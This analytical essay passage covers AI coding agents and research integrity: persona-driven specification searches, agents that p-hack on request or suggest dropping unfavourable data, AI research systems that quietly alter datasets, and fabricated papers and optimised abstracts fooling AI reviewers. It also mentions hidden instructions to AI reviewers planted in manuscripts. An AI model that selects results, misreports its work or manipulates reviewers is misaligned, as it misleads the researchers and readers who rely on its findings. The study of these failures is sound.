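A coding agent is a language-model system that can open files, write code and run it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had such agents each fit 100 different statistical models to a dataset, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68 per agent. By the formula in the previous section, 14 independent tests of a useless drug give a better-than-even chance of a false positive, and they would cost about 24 cents. Tests on the same data overlap, so a real search would need more than 14, but it would still cost very little. When each extra analysis took hours of someone's time, that effort limited the search. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes this friction as nearly gone.

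Many researchers already work this way. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. These figures may somewhat overstate use at the time, because the survey appears to be one for which Anthropic recruited respondents by offering access to Claude Max accounts.

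### Opposing beliefs, same data

Miao and his co-authors picked four questions on which human researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they took one large existing dataset and wrote two opposing personas. Each persona was a short paragraph in the agent's instructions that stated a belief, such as that immigration erodes support for welfare. All the agents had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result.

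Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, such as the outcome, sample, control variables and statistical method. The agent could review all its earlier results when planning the next round, and at the end it picked one of its 100 specifications to report. With 20 agents per persona, the four questions produced 160 reports.

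On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with people, because George Borjas and Nate Breznau had studied 42 research teams who analysed the same survey data and whose prior views were on record. Teams with opposite views differed on average by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points in the estimated change in welfare support for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share. Agents with opposite personas differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. Miao and colleagues call the gap ideological, but they sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare, which isn't quite the same as opposing immigration. Agents with opposite personas also reached different conclusions on the other three questions. Similar gaps appeared when OpenAI's Codex replaced Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent, and when every agent had to estimate the same prespecified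 quantity.

The gap in statistical significance was much larger for the agents than for people, with z-statistics differing by 5.7 between the two personas and by 0.6 between the two groups of human teams.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that any link with attitudes to welfare was accidental. The personas still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. This is probably the study's cleanest result, because there was no real link to find. But the gap was only two-fifths as large as with the real data. The rest of the real-data gap presumably comes from real patterns, such as lasting differences between countries, that some specifications bring out and others remove.

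### Exploration and selection

Human researchers rarely record the analyses they try and discard, but an agent can log all of them. In the logs, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions in the first round. The gap widened each round as the agents used their earlier results to decide what to try next. The specification each agent chose to report also fitted its persona better than its average specification from round ten. Exploring over successive rounds and selecting what to report both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

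The agents' working notes show how exploration can drift. Two agents with opposite personas each ran a simple regression and found small negative effects of immigration on support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated these as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates and decided to control for them. A human statistician could defend either reaction, and each is a forking path in Gelman and Loken's sense. However, controlling for country made a negative conclusion slightly more likely across the whole set of specifications, so this step was a poor way to reach the persona's preferred answer.

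The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Specifications based on the flow of immigrants (how many arrive) were much more likely to give a positive effect, while those based on the stock (how many live in a country) were much less likely to. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

### What a reviewer can see

All of these results come from reports that had passed a methodological review by an AI model from a different company than the one behind the analysis. The reviewer read a summary of each report and checked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), with no significant difference in pass rates between opposing personas. People with PhD-level statistical training then reviewed 40 of the analyses, three people to each, without knowing that an AI had produced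 them. A majority passed 31 of them (78%).

This test was fairly lenient. Another agent had repaired statistical errors in the reports before the review. The human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly, and they passed 69% of the reports on average. A stricter panel would no doubt reject more reports, but it would still face a problem largely unrelated to strictness.

The summaries gave the outcome, exposure, sample, controls and method, about as much as a published paper gives. They would read the same whether the agent had chosen the specification before opening the data or picked it from 100 for its result. A summary doesn't reveal that selection because it leaves out the other 99 specifications. On the immigration question, 4,392 specifications passed the AI review. About 71% of them gave a negative estimate, which leaves more than a thousand acceptable analyses for someone who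 wants a positive estimate.

A journal could ask for the agent's log as well. That would expose a search within one run, but an author could run the agent five times and submit the log they liked best.

### Asking for a result

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested what agents do when the user openly wants a particular answer. They ran agents 640 times on four published null results, using eight prompts. The agents resisted direct pressure to find a significant result, but gave way when the prompt presented a search through specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty. For instance, if a user asked how large the effect could plausibly be, the agent would try many specifications and report the largest estimate. This is hard to fix because the request is legitimate if the user reports the whole range.

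Miao and his co-authors cite this study together with *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu. They say explicit prompting inflated the estimates in both studies, but ordinary or directional wording shifted them only modestly. Their finding that a stated belief is enough is therefore stronger than the earlier evidence suggests.

It also conflicts with a study of the same immigration data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each. An anti-immigration prior in the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. My-side bias of the kind Miao's team found may appear only under their conditions, where an agent sees its results over ten rounds and then has to choose a single headline. The personas in Miao's study hardly differed in round one. But the two studies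 also used different models and prompts, so this explanation is a guess.

When Claude Code was instructed to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it judged the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs instead of 10%, while its estimates stayed almost the same. An analyst normally needs a rule for getting from many estimates to one verdict, for example that four out of six have to be negative and significant. Under the new instruction, the agent tended to omit the rule rather than loosen it. Checking only the estimates would have missed the change, but asking for the decision rule has a good chance of catching it.

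*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on published results, using prompts that nudged them towards confirming the original findings. On results that do not reproduce, accuracy fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Overall accuracy can hide this drop. It held steady for Claude Code and rose for Codex, presumably because the nudge helps when the published answer is right.

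More recent models also report false positives. Gunsilius and his co-authors gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The determined human p-hacker simulated by Simmons and colleagues got one 60.7% of the time. The agents' rates would probably be lower with a fixed hypothesis, because this request was unusually open and let them choose the question as well as the analysis. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had used the data to decide which tests to count.

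Similar requests come up in ordinary work, such as the A/B tests in which technology companies show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta with these tests. One user asked it whether the difference between versions was significant in any seven-day period. Another had noticed that the result became significant without a certain date, and asked for a valid reason to remove that date. In some sessions the agent itself recommended p-hacking, for example by dropping days with unfavourable readings.

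Meta's engineers designed the agent to do no calculations itself, and tested code produces every figure in its reports. This guards against made-up numbers, but someone can still p-hack by searching through correct numbers for a favorable one. The company now audits finished sessions for such searches, but Daley and colleagues don't report how often they occur.

### Significance from the choice of model

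Language models can also produce the data that researchers analyse. A political scientist might have a model label thousands of speeches by whether they are about the economy, then test whether conservatives talk about it more. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 such tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and several wordings of the prompts, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the reference labels did show an effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%.

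The 94.4% is less surprising than it looks, because about 56 independent tests of a non-existent effect would produce at least one significant result about as often, and 18 models with three prompts each already allow 54 tries. It also slightly overstates the rate of false findings, because an effect that is non-significant in the reference labels may still exist. It is more worrying that a researcher can do all the searching while making the data and still run only a single regression, even one fixed in advance.

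Even a reasonable configuration chosen without regard to the result led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models tested. These errors more often missed a real effect than found a false one. For p-values close to 0.05, the error rate approached 70%. Using 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate to around 10%, while mixing human and model labels without a statistical correction gave a rate of 30% to 40%.

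### The m-value

A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks what other data might have shown. Miao and his co-authors propose an m-value, short for multiverse value, which holds the data fixed and asks what other analyses might have shown. Agents with varied personas generate a large number of specifications, an AI reviewer removes those with major errors, and the reported result is then ranked among the rest:

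m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

Suppose agents produce 1,000 acceptable analyses of the migraine trial, and the team has reported a benefit of one headache day a month. If only 12 of the 1,000 show a benefit that large, m is 2 × 0.012, or 0.024. The team may have calculated its p-value of 0.04 correctly, but it chose an unusual analysis and ought to explain why. If 300 of the 1,000 show such a benefit, m is 0.6 and the team's choice was ordinary.

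For the immigration question, the full set of agent analyses cost about $100. If the human teams' results had been random draws from that set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% of all their results did, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. Miao and his co-authors see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

That may be partly right, but people may also analyse data in more varied ways than agents do. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) quotes a paper by Serafin Grundl in which agents and humans obtained similar median estimates on the same tasks, but the human estimates had wider tails. Wider tails would produce too many small m-values even if every team had reported the first analysis it tried.

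An m-value also measures how unusual an analysis is, not how good it is. A specialist who knows that the usual method is biased may use a rarer, better one and will then get a small m-value. If nearly all the analyses in the comparison set share a bias, a wrong result will get a reassuringly large m-value. The calculation covers a single dataset, so it would not reveal that a team had tried three datasets and reported one. The m-value also depends on which agent, prompts and personas generate the comparison set, although in the immigration case a set built with Codex agreed with the original on 93% of classifications at the 0.05 level.

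### Preregistering for the next model

Ordinary preregistration protects a study best when the data do not exist yet. If the data are a language model's labels, a researcher can produce them in private, adjust the prompt until the labels look right, and only then register the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest registering the prompt, the settings and the analysis, together with a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory analysis must use the first eligible model released after registration.

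Suppose the migraine team has a language model read patients' diaries and judge whether the second month was better than the first. The second month was actually better for half of the patients. After trying ten prompts, the team finds one that leads the model to judge the second month better for 61% of them. The team registers this prompt and commits to using it with the next standard model from any of four named companies. Six weeks later a new model comes out, and the result falls to 51%. The apparent improvement disappears because the team could not have tuned its prompt to a model that did not yet exist.

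The researchers tried the idea on 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, in two tasks with known answers. One task was to pick which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The other was to find AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by humans. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 72.7% of cases for the diaries and 73.9% for the reviews. In a preregistered test of the protocol, seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them failed to produce one on the first eligible new model.

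Much of the 72.7% diary figure could reflect chance. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model choosing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, and after reaching it once would fail the next test 69% of the time. Removing lucky results is useful, but it is easier than stopping someone who has found a prompt that biases every model in the same direction. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the simulated researcher chose strategically which combination to register.

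The protocol does not protect against choices that the researcher fitted to the underlying data. If the migraine team had dropped inconvenient patients before registering, the next model would read the same favourable selection of diaries. For the same reason, the protocol offers little protection when an agent analyses an existing survey, as in the immigration experiments.

### Replaying the agent

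Gunsilius and his co-authors have a remedy for that situation, which relies on the fact that one can reset an agent and run it again. They give it random portions of the data with the original prompt and record whether it chooses the same analysis. An agent that chooses an analysis more often when its p-value happens to be low is selecting on the result, and the p-value needs a correction:

corrected p = p × (how often the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at or below p) ÷ (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

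Suppose an agent reports that the migraine drug works in women, with p = 0.03. In the replays, it chooses to analyse women 60% of the time when that analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less, and 25% of the time otherwise. If the drug does nothing, p-values that low occur in 3% of datasets, so the agent would choose women 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.25 = 26% of the time overall. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 0.60 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.07, so the finding is no longer significant.

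In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when its result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently settled on the same specification, so there was little to correct.

The method needs many expensive reruns. It assumes that the agent accurately describes what it did and that the user wrote the prompt before seeing any results. A user who reads the first answer, rewords the request and tries again is p-hacking. Gunsilius and colleagues deliberately leave out this kind of p-hacking because they can replay the agent but not the person. Meta's users, who already knew which date they wanted to remove, were doing this.

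## Peer review and papers written to persuade it

### What a reviewer can check

Almost all the searching described so far happens before a manuscript exists, so peer reviewers never see it. A reviewer of the migraine trial might get thirty pages and spend a few hours on them. A specialist can notice an unsuitable statistical test, numbers that differ between a table and the text, or an earlier trial that the authors overlooked. But no reviewer can establish in a few hours whether the patients existed, how many analyses the team ran, or whether the code does what the methods section describes. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman notes in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that most reviewers have little incentive to look past the text, even when authors submit their code and data.

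Reviewers judge soundness partly by features they can see on the page, and authors can supply most of these without doing better research. For example, careful experiments tend to give cleaner results, but so does leaving out the untidy experiments. If a paper reports four studies that each had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, all four would be significant only about 6% of the time (0.5^4), so a perfect record ought to worry a reviewer more than a single failure would.

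Reviewers find a familiar method reassuring because they know its usual mistakes, whereas checking an unfamiliar one might take days. Confident framing persuades them because authors with strong evidence usually write confidently, but anyone can write that way. Journals also want novelty for its own sake, and *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* notes that novel, significant results are more likely to reach high-impact journals. But results are often surprising because they conflict with earlier evidence, which makes them less likely to be true, so a reviewer who rewards novelty should be stricter about everything else.

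Polished prose may be becoming a weaker signal of a paper's quality. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 sources, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that yearly growth in submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% after it. Over the same period, acceptance became a weaker predictor of later citations. Two proposed explanations are that good writing became easier to produce and that reviewers had less time for each paper, but the data don't distinguish between them.

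### Clear writing and spin

Spin means presenting results so that they look more favourable than they are, usually without stating anything false. Suppose the migraine trial had disappointed its authors, and the first draft of their abstract read:

> We tested a drug against placebo in 240 migraine patients and measured headache days, headache hours and painkiller use over three months. Patients on the drug had 1.0 fewer headache days a month than those on placebo, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Headache hours and painkiller use did not differ. In patients with severe migraine, one of six subgroups, the reduction was 2.1 headache days a month (p = 0.03). Dizziness led 12 patients on the drug and 5 on placebo to stop treatment.

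A good editor might turn this into:

> We gave 240 migraine patients a drug or a placebo for three months. Patients on the drug had 1.0 fewer headache days a month, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.09). Headache hours and painkiller use did not differ. In one of six subgroups, patients with severe migraine, the difference was 2.1 days (p = 0.03). Twelve patients on the drug and five on the placebo stopped because of dizziness.

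An ambitious co-author might prefer:

> Severe migraine is a devastating condition with few good treatments. In a rigorous randomized trial, our novel drug cut headache days by 2.1 a month in patients with severe disease (p = 0.03), with a favourable trend in the whole population. Most patients tolerated the drug well. These findings open the way to targeted treatment for those who need it most.

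Every number in the co-author's version is correct, but it leaves out the p-value for the main result, the two outcomes that showed no effect, the extra cases of dizziness and the other five subgroups. If the subgroups don't overlap, a drug that does nothing has a 26% chance of reaching significance in at least one of the six.

One way to tell the two kinds of editing apart is to ask whether a reader could guess the full results more accurately from the new abstract than from the old one. The editor's version shows the trial's weaknesses, which were hard to find in the draft. Wang and colleagues separate legitimate revision from manipulation in much the same way, but accept that some cases are hard to classify. For example, moving the discussion of earlier work may clarify what is new or merely make the same contribution look bigger.

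A reviewer can catch the co-author by reading the results tables. A journal editor who screens papers by abstract and covering letter probably can't.

### The natural selection of bad science

Authors who write like the ambitious co-author may publish in better journals and train more students, who learn to write that way too. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a model of this process for research methods. It has 100 competing labs, each with a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for rigour. The simplest version with changing effort repeats these steps a million times:

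1. Each lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), so careful labs start fewer.
2. The lab picks a new hypothesis at random. One in ten is true.
3. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W, the lab's power, which stays at 0.8. A false one does so with probability W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e), so effort prevents false positives.
4. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. Each publication earns the lab a point.
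5. Out of ten labs drawn at random, the oldest closes. Out of another ten, the one with the most points founds a new lab, which inherits its effort level, occasionally with a small random change.

All labs start with an effort of 75, which gives the conventional 5% false-positive rate. The formulas imply the following output for labs at three levels of effort:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Publications per step | True findings per step | Share of publications that are false |
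|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 0.68 | 0.08 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one, so its methods spread, and in the simulations average effort falls towards the minimum. The whole decline comes from which labs get copied, since no lab cheats or responds to incentives. Careless labs also publish slightly more true findings, because the model holds power at 0.8 however sloppy the work is. The decline does harm because readers can no longer tell the true findings from the false ones.

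Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it, which should have favoured rigour. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its lowest level. With enough replication, the average careful lab can do better than the average careless one. But the labs that get copied are the top performers, which tend to be careless labs lucky enough to avoid a failed replication.

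*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a coding error that reviewers of the original paper had missed. A new program, written only from the original paper's description, gave a different result in one experiment because the original code had ignored each lab's own tendency to replicate. With the error corrected, labs first turn almost entirely to replication, which is always publishable in the model, and later abandon it for careless new work. Smaldino and McElreath's published correction (2023) confirms that the main conclusion still holds. The error had gone uncorrected for more than six years in an influential paper, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have found it.

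### Objections to the model

In the model, labs choose their hypotheses at random. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let effort improve the choice of hypothesis as well, so that the share of true ones rises from 1% for the laziest labs towards 25% for the most careful. A lab that cuts corners then tests worse hypotheses, gets fewer positive results and publishes less. The field has two stable states, one rigorous and one careless, and where it ends up depends on where it starts. Raising the share of true hypotheses to 25% for every lab did not help, because careless labs then had hypotheses as good as those of careful labs.

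This seems the most serious objection, because choosing good questions does take work in most fields. But with these numbers and no replication, the rigorous state is stable only if the best available methods keep the false-positive rate to about 8% or less. A field where researchers routinely use a lot of undisclosed flexibility may not meet that condition.

Another objection is that the model rewards only output. *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure*, which describes a similar model, concedes that its bad outcomes arise only when publication counts dominate careers. Smaldino and McElreath also say that many hiring committees try to judge quality. Their model also has no real reviewers, and its journals consider only whether a result is positive. Reviewers who could detect even some careless work would weaken the selection, and random inspections might do the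 same. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* proposes such inspections based on simulations with an adapted version of the model.

The evidence from real science is suggestive. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no improvement despite decades of complaints. That fits their model, but the expense of large samples could also explain it. *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?* (Fanelli, 2010) found that American papers were more likely to support their hypotheses if the corresponding author worked in a state that produced more papers per head. Pressure to publish might explain this, but productive labs might also choose better hypotheses, as in Stewart and Plotkin's model.

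It is also unclear whether pressure to publish has grown. New biologists at the French research agency CNRS had 22 publications on average in 2013, up from 12.5 about a decade earlier. Yet *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* reports no long-term rise. These findings could both be true if researchers now co-author more papers. A constant publication rate doesn't refute the model, which requires only that labs differ in output and that the productive ones are copied.

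### Paper mills, fake reviewers and citation rings

Some gaming of peer review is an organised business, and much of it is fraud in the sense used earlier. Paper mills are companies that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* that journals have published more than 400,000 suspected mill papers in 20 years. After buying a rival, Hindawi, the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 such papers and closed 19 journals.

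Estimates of how common these papers are vary a lot. Scancar and colleagues trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted mill papers, then screened 2.6 million cancer papers and flagged 9.87% of them. That figure measures resemblance to the retracted papers, and if the model wrongly flagged 5% of genuine papers, those errors would make up about half of it. Scancar and colleagues also cite an estimate of 3% for biology and medicine as a whole, while *Fake publications in biomedical science* puts the share at 5.8% in 2023, or about 107,800 articles.

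Other groups corrupt the reviewers. The publisher Frontiers found about 35 authors who appeared to be colluding, some by reviewing papers by former co-authors without disclosing the connection (Retraction Watch, *Frontiers to retract 122 articles, links thousands in other publishers’ journals*, 2025). Members of citation rings use reviews to collect citations. One network produced 195 reviews with shared boilerplate text and recommended citing its members' work in 186 of them. Authors complied in 142 articles.

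Publishers also profit from volume. Elsevier's *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* roughly doubled its output to over 9,600 articles in 2024 and later retracted more than 100 for manipulated peer review, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* (2026).

### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

AI systems now write reviews too. Wang and colleagues' survey includes an estimate that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews in 2024. In 2026 the AAAI conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review an official AI review without a score.

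Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested whether papers with no research behind them can fool language-model reviewers. OpenAI's GPT-5 invented results and wrote machine-learning papers around them, using five kinds of persuasion separately and then all together. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues used 200 real ICLR submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one roughly matches the conference's 32% acceptance rate, and the looser one is the score above which real papers had an estimated 50% chance of human acceptance.

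| What the fabricated papers relied on | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements over earlier methods | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Precise-looking statistics and tidy tables | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Professional, consistent presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to flatter the new method | 32.0% | 49.0% |
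| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% |

Even the least successful type of paper did about as well as genuine submissions. The most successful type simply claimed enormous gains, which should have prompted the most suspicion. The o3 model raised integrity concerns about 38% of those papers, but still gave a third of the flagged papers a score high enough for acceptance.

When the reviewers were told to look for fabrication in a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that no flagged paper should be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would stop reviewers from accepting papers they had flagged themselves, but o3 also flagged 45% of the genuine papers, so senior reviewers would have many false alarms to check.

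These models are now old, and they read each paper once without running any code. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. On the other hand, GPT-5 wrote the papers without seeing any reviewer's scores, and an author who can query the reviewer repeatedly has an easier task.

### Rewriting only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, gave an AI system that advantage but let it change only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. The system usually wrote four new abstracts, had an AI reviewer score each one six times, kept the best and repeated this for five rounds. The experiment covered 100 papers, and the main results come from the 80 that conferences had rejected. About 38% of attacks succeeded, meaning scores rose significantly across eight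 reviews of each version. Successful attacks raised the score by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. An attack took about five minutes and cost $1.

A paper counts toward the 38% if any of three rewriting strategies worked. By the formula for repeated tests, three useless strategies would produce at least one success up to 14% of the time, so the effect is real but somewhat smaller than it looks.

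Writing a fresh abstract from a summary of the paper worked better than exaggeration, especially on GPT 5.4 Mini. Some of the new abstracts may just have been clearer, which would be a legitimate reason for a higher presentation score but a poor one for a higher soundness score. Soundness scores rose as well, although the experiments had not changed.

Another experiment in Wang and colleagues' survey tested the reverse. Researchers edited published papers, making 391 edits that broke the support for a scientific claim and 540 harmless ones. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two. An automated reviewer that responds to wording and overlooks broken arguments is a very poor gatekeeper, because it rewards effort that doesn't improve the research. The AI reviewer that passed most of the persona-driven analyses had a different weakness, since it read only summaries.

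Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which is cruder than optimizing an abstract. An audit in July 2025 found 18 such preprints. Hidden instructions sway some models much more easily than others. Venues can search for hidden text and punish it as misconduct, but an optimized abstract is hard to distinguish from one that was edited in the ordinary way.

### AI-written papers in human review

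Papers produced by AI systems have also passed human review. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists several, produced with varying amounts of human help, that were accepted at ICLR 2025 workshops and the main ACL 2025 conference. These acceptances show that such systems can write a paper reviewers find acceptable. They are weak evidence of the systems' typical output, because people decided which papers to submit and celebrated the ones that got in.

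Results from a larger sample are less favorable. Wang and colleagues describe an automated system that produced 166 complete machine-learning papers. Reviewers assessed 140 of them and gave an average score of 3.17 on an ICLR-style scale. Only 11.4% averaged at least six, which is around the borderline for acceptance. The most common major weakness was insufficient experimental evidence.

Accepted papers may also contain hidden faults in how the work was done. Luo and colleagues gave two open-source research systems an invented task with known pitfalls. Both systems selected which experiments to report partly by their test results, which is a form of p-hacking. They also sometimes made up or cut down datasets without mentioning it in the paper, but neither trained on the test data or deliberately chose flattering measures. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers identified such faults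 with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the code and activity logs.

### Policies, code checks and replication

Conferences have responded with rules on AI use. AISTATS 2026 lets authors use AI if they take responsibility for the result, but forbids reviewers from using language models. ICML 2026 put hidden markers in manuscripts to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to, and people checked the suspected cases. Rules for authors may have little effect. Detected AI writing has grown at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies, though missing adoption dates make this comparison weak. Rules on AI also don't affect a person who writes an abstract that spins the results.

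Luo and colleagues want venues to require logs and code for AI-generated research. Reviewers could then see more, but this material is often missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 automated research systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Checking also still seems to need people. In a randomized study of 103 teams that assessed whether published research could be reproduced, human teams succeeded 94% of the time, AI-assisted teams 91%, and AI-led teams about 37%.

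Replicating a study after publication provides a check that good writing can't influence. A team that repeats the migraine trial counts headaches and can ignore the abstract. But Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of psychological studies are ever replicated, and authors often dispute failed replications. Hullman expects AI to make replication much cheaper, at least for studies that can run online. Registered Reports address the problem earlier, because journals accept a study before it has any results for the authors to spin.

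AI reviewers may also catch errors that people miss. In a study of 82 papers from *Nature* journals, 45 scientists judged the criticisms in human and AI reviews. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. However, its individual criticisms were less often correct. AI reviews also resembled one another more than human reviews did, so an author who has satisfied one AI reviewer has probably satisfied several.

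Hullman now has her students run AI checks on their papers before submission, and finds that the checks catch even subtle mistakes in notation and argument. Fixing a real mistake to satisfy a checker is not gaming, so this kind of optimization can improve science. Making such checks policy would make papers more robust, but she worries that it would also give authors a reason to avoid questions that are hard to test in standard ways, which is the distortion Campbell's law predicts.

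## Drug regulators and trials designed for approval

A company cannot sell a drug in the United States if the FDA rejects it, whereas an academic can send a rejected paper to another journal. A successful drug can also earn billions of dollars, so companies have much more to gain from a favourable verdict than most academics do. But a drug regulator can discuss a trial's design before the first patient enrols and demand the full data afterwards, which a peer reviewer normally can't.

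### A company's bet

To win approval, a company pays for one or more pivotal trials, the late and usually large trials meant to establish whether a drug works. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) treats such a trial as a bet. In its example, the company knows whether its drug works and the regulator doesn't. The trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, compared with 80% for an effective one.

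| Approval pays | Average result for a useless drug | Average result for an effective drug |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million loss | $70 million gain |
| $1 billion | $40 million gain | $790 million gain |

When approval pays $100 million, companies with useless drugs don't seek it and every approved drug works, but when it pays $1 billion, they do. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and each useless drug has a 5% chance of approval, the useless drugs produce one approval on average. The effective drug has an 80% chance and produces 0.8, so 56% of approved drugs are useless. The test is equally strict at both payoffs, so the difference comes entirely from which companies choose to take it.

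Nobody in this example tampers with data or tries a second analysis. In general, it pays to test a useless drug if

chance of a false positive × payoff from approval > cost of the trial

With a 5% false-positive rate, a company can expect to profit from testing an ineffective drug only if approval would earn more than 20 times the cost of the trial. Lowering the rate to 0.5% raises that threshold to 200 times. For a $10 million trial and a $1 billion payoff, this turns an expected gain of $40 million into an expected loss of $5 million.

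In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) credit Aleksey Tetenov (2016) with introducing this version of the problem. Tetenov tied the false-positive rate to the ratio of a trial's cost to the profit from approval.

A regulator can also infer something about a drug's chances from the company's decision to run a trial. If approval pays ten times the cost of the trial, a company that runs one must expect at least a 10% chance of approval. A useless drug passes a test with a 2.5% false-positive rate only 2.5% of the time, so if companies judge their chances accurately, at most a quarter of these approvals can be for useless drugs. Shi and colleagues prove a tighter bound that also covers companies that dislike risk. Most companies dislike it to some degree, and one that fears lawsuits or a damaged reputation will want better odds before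 it runs a trial.

### Rewards capped by e-values

An e-value, like a p-value, measures evidence against the hypothesis that a drug does nothing, but stronger evidence means a larger e-value and a smaller p-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines it as a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It is like the money a gambler has after betting $1 at fair odds that the drug does something. If the drug does nothing, the gambler ends up with no more than $1 on average, so ending up with $40 is good evidence that the drug does something.

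For example, suppose a useless drug has a 1% chance of a strong result and a 4% chance of a moderate one. A regulator could assign an e-value of 40 to a strong result, 15 to a moderate one and 0 to anything else. The average e-value for a useless drug is then 0.01 × 40 + 0.04 × 15 = 1.

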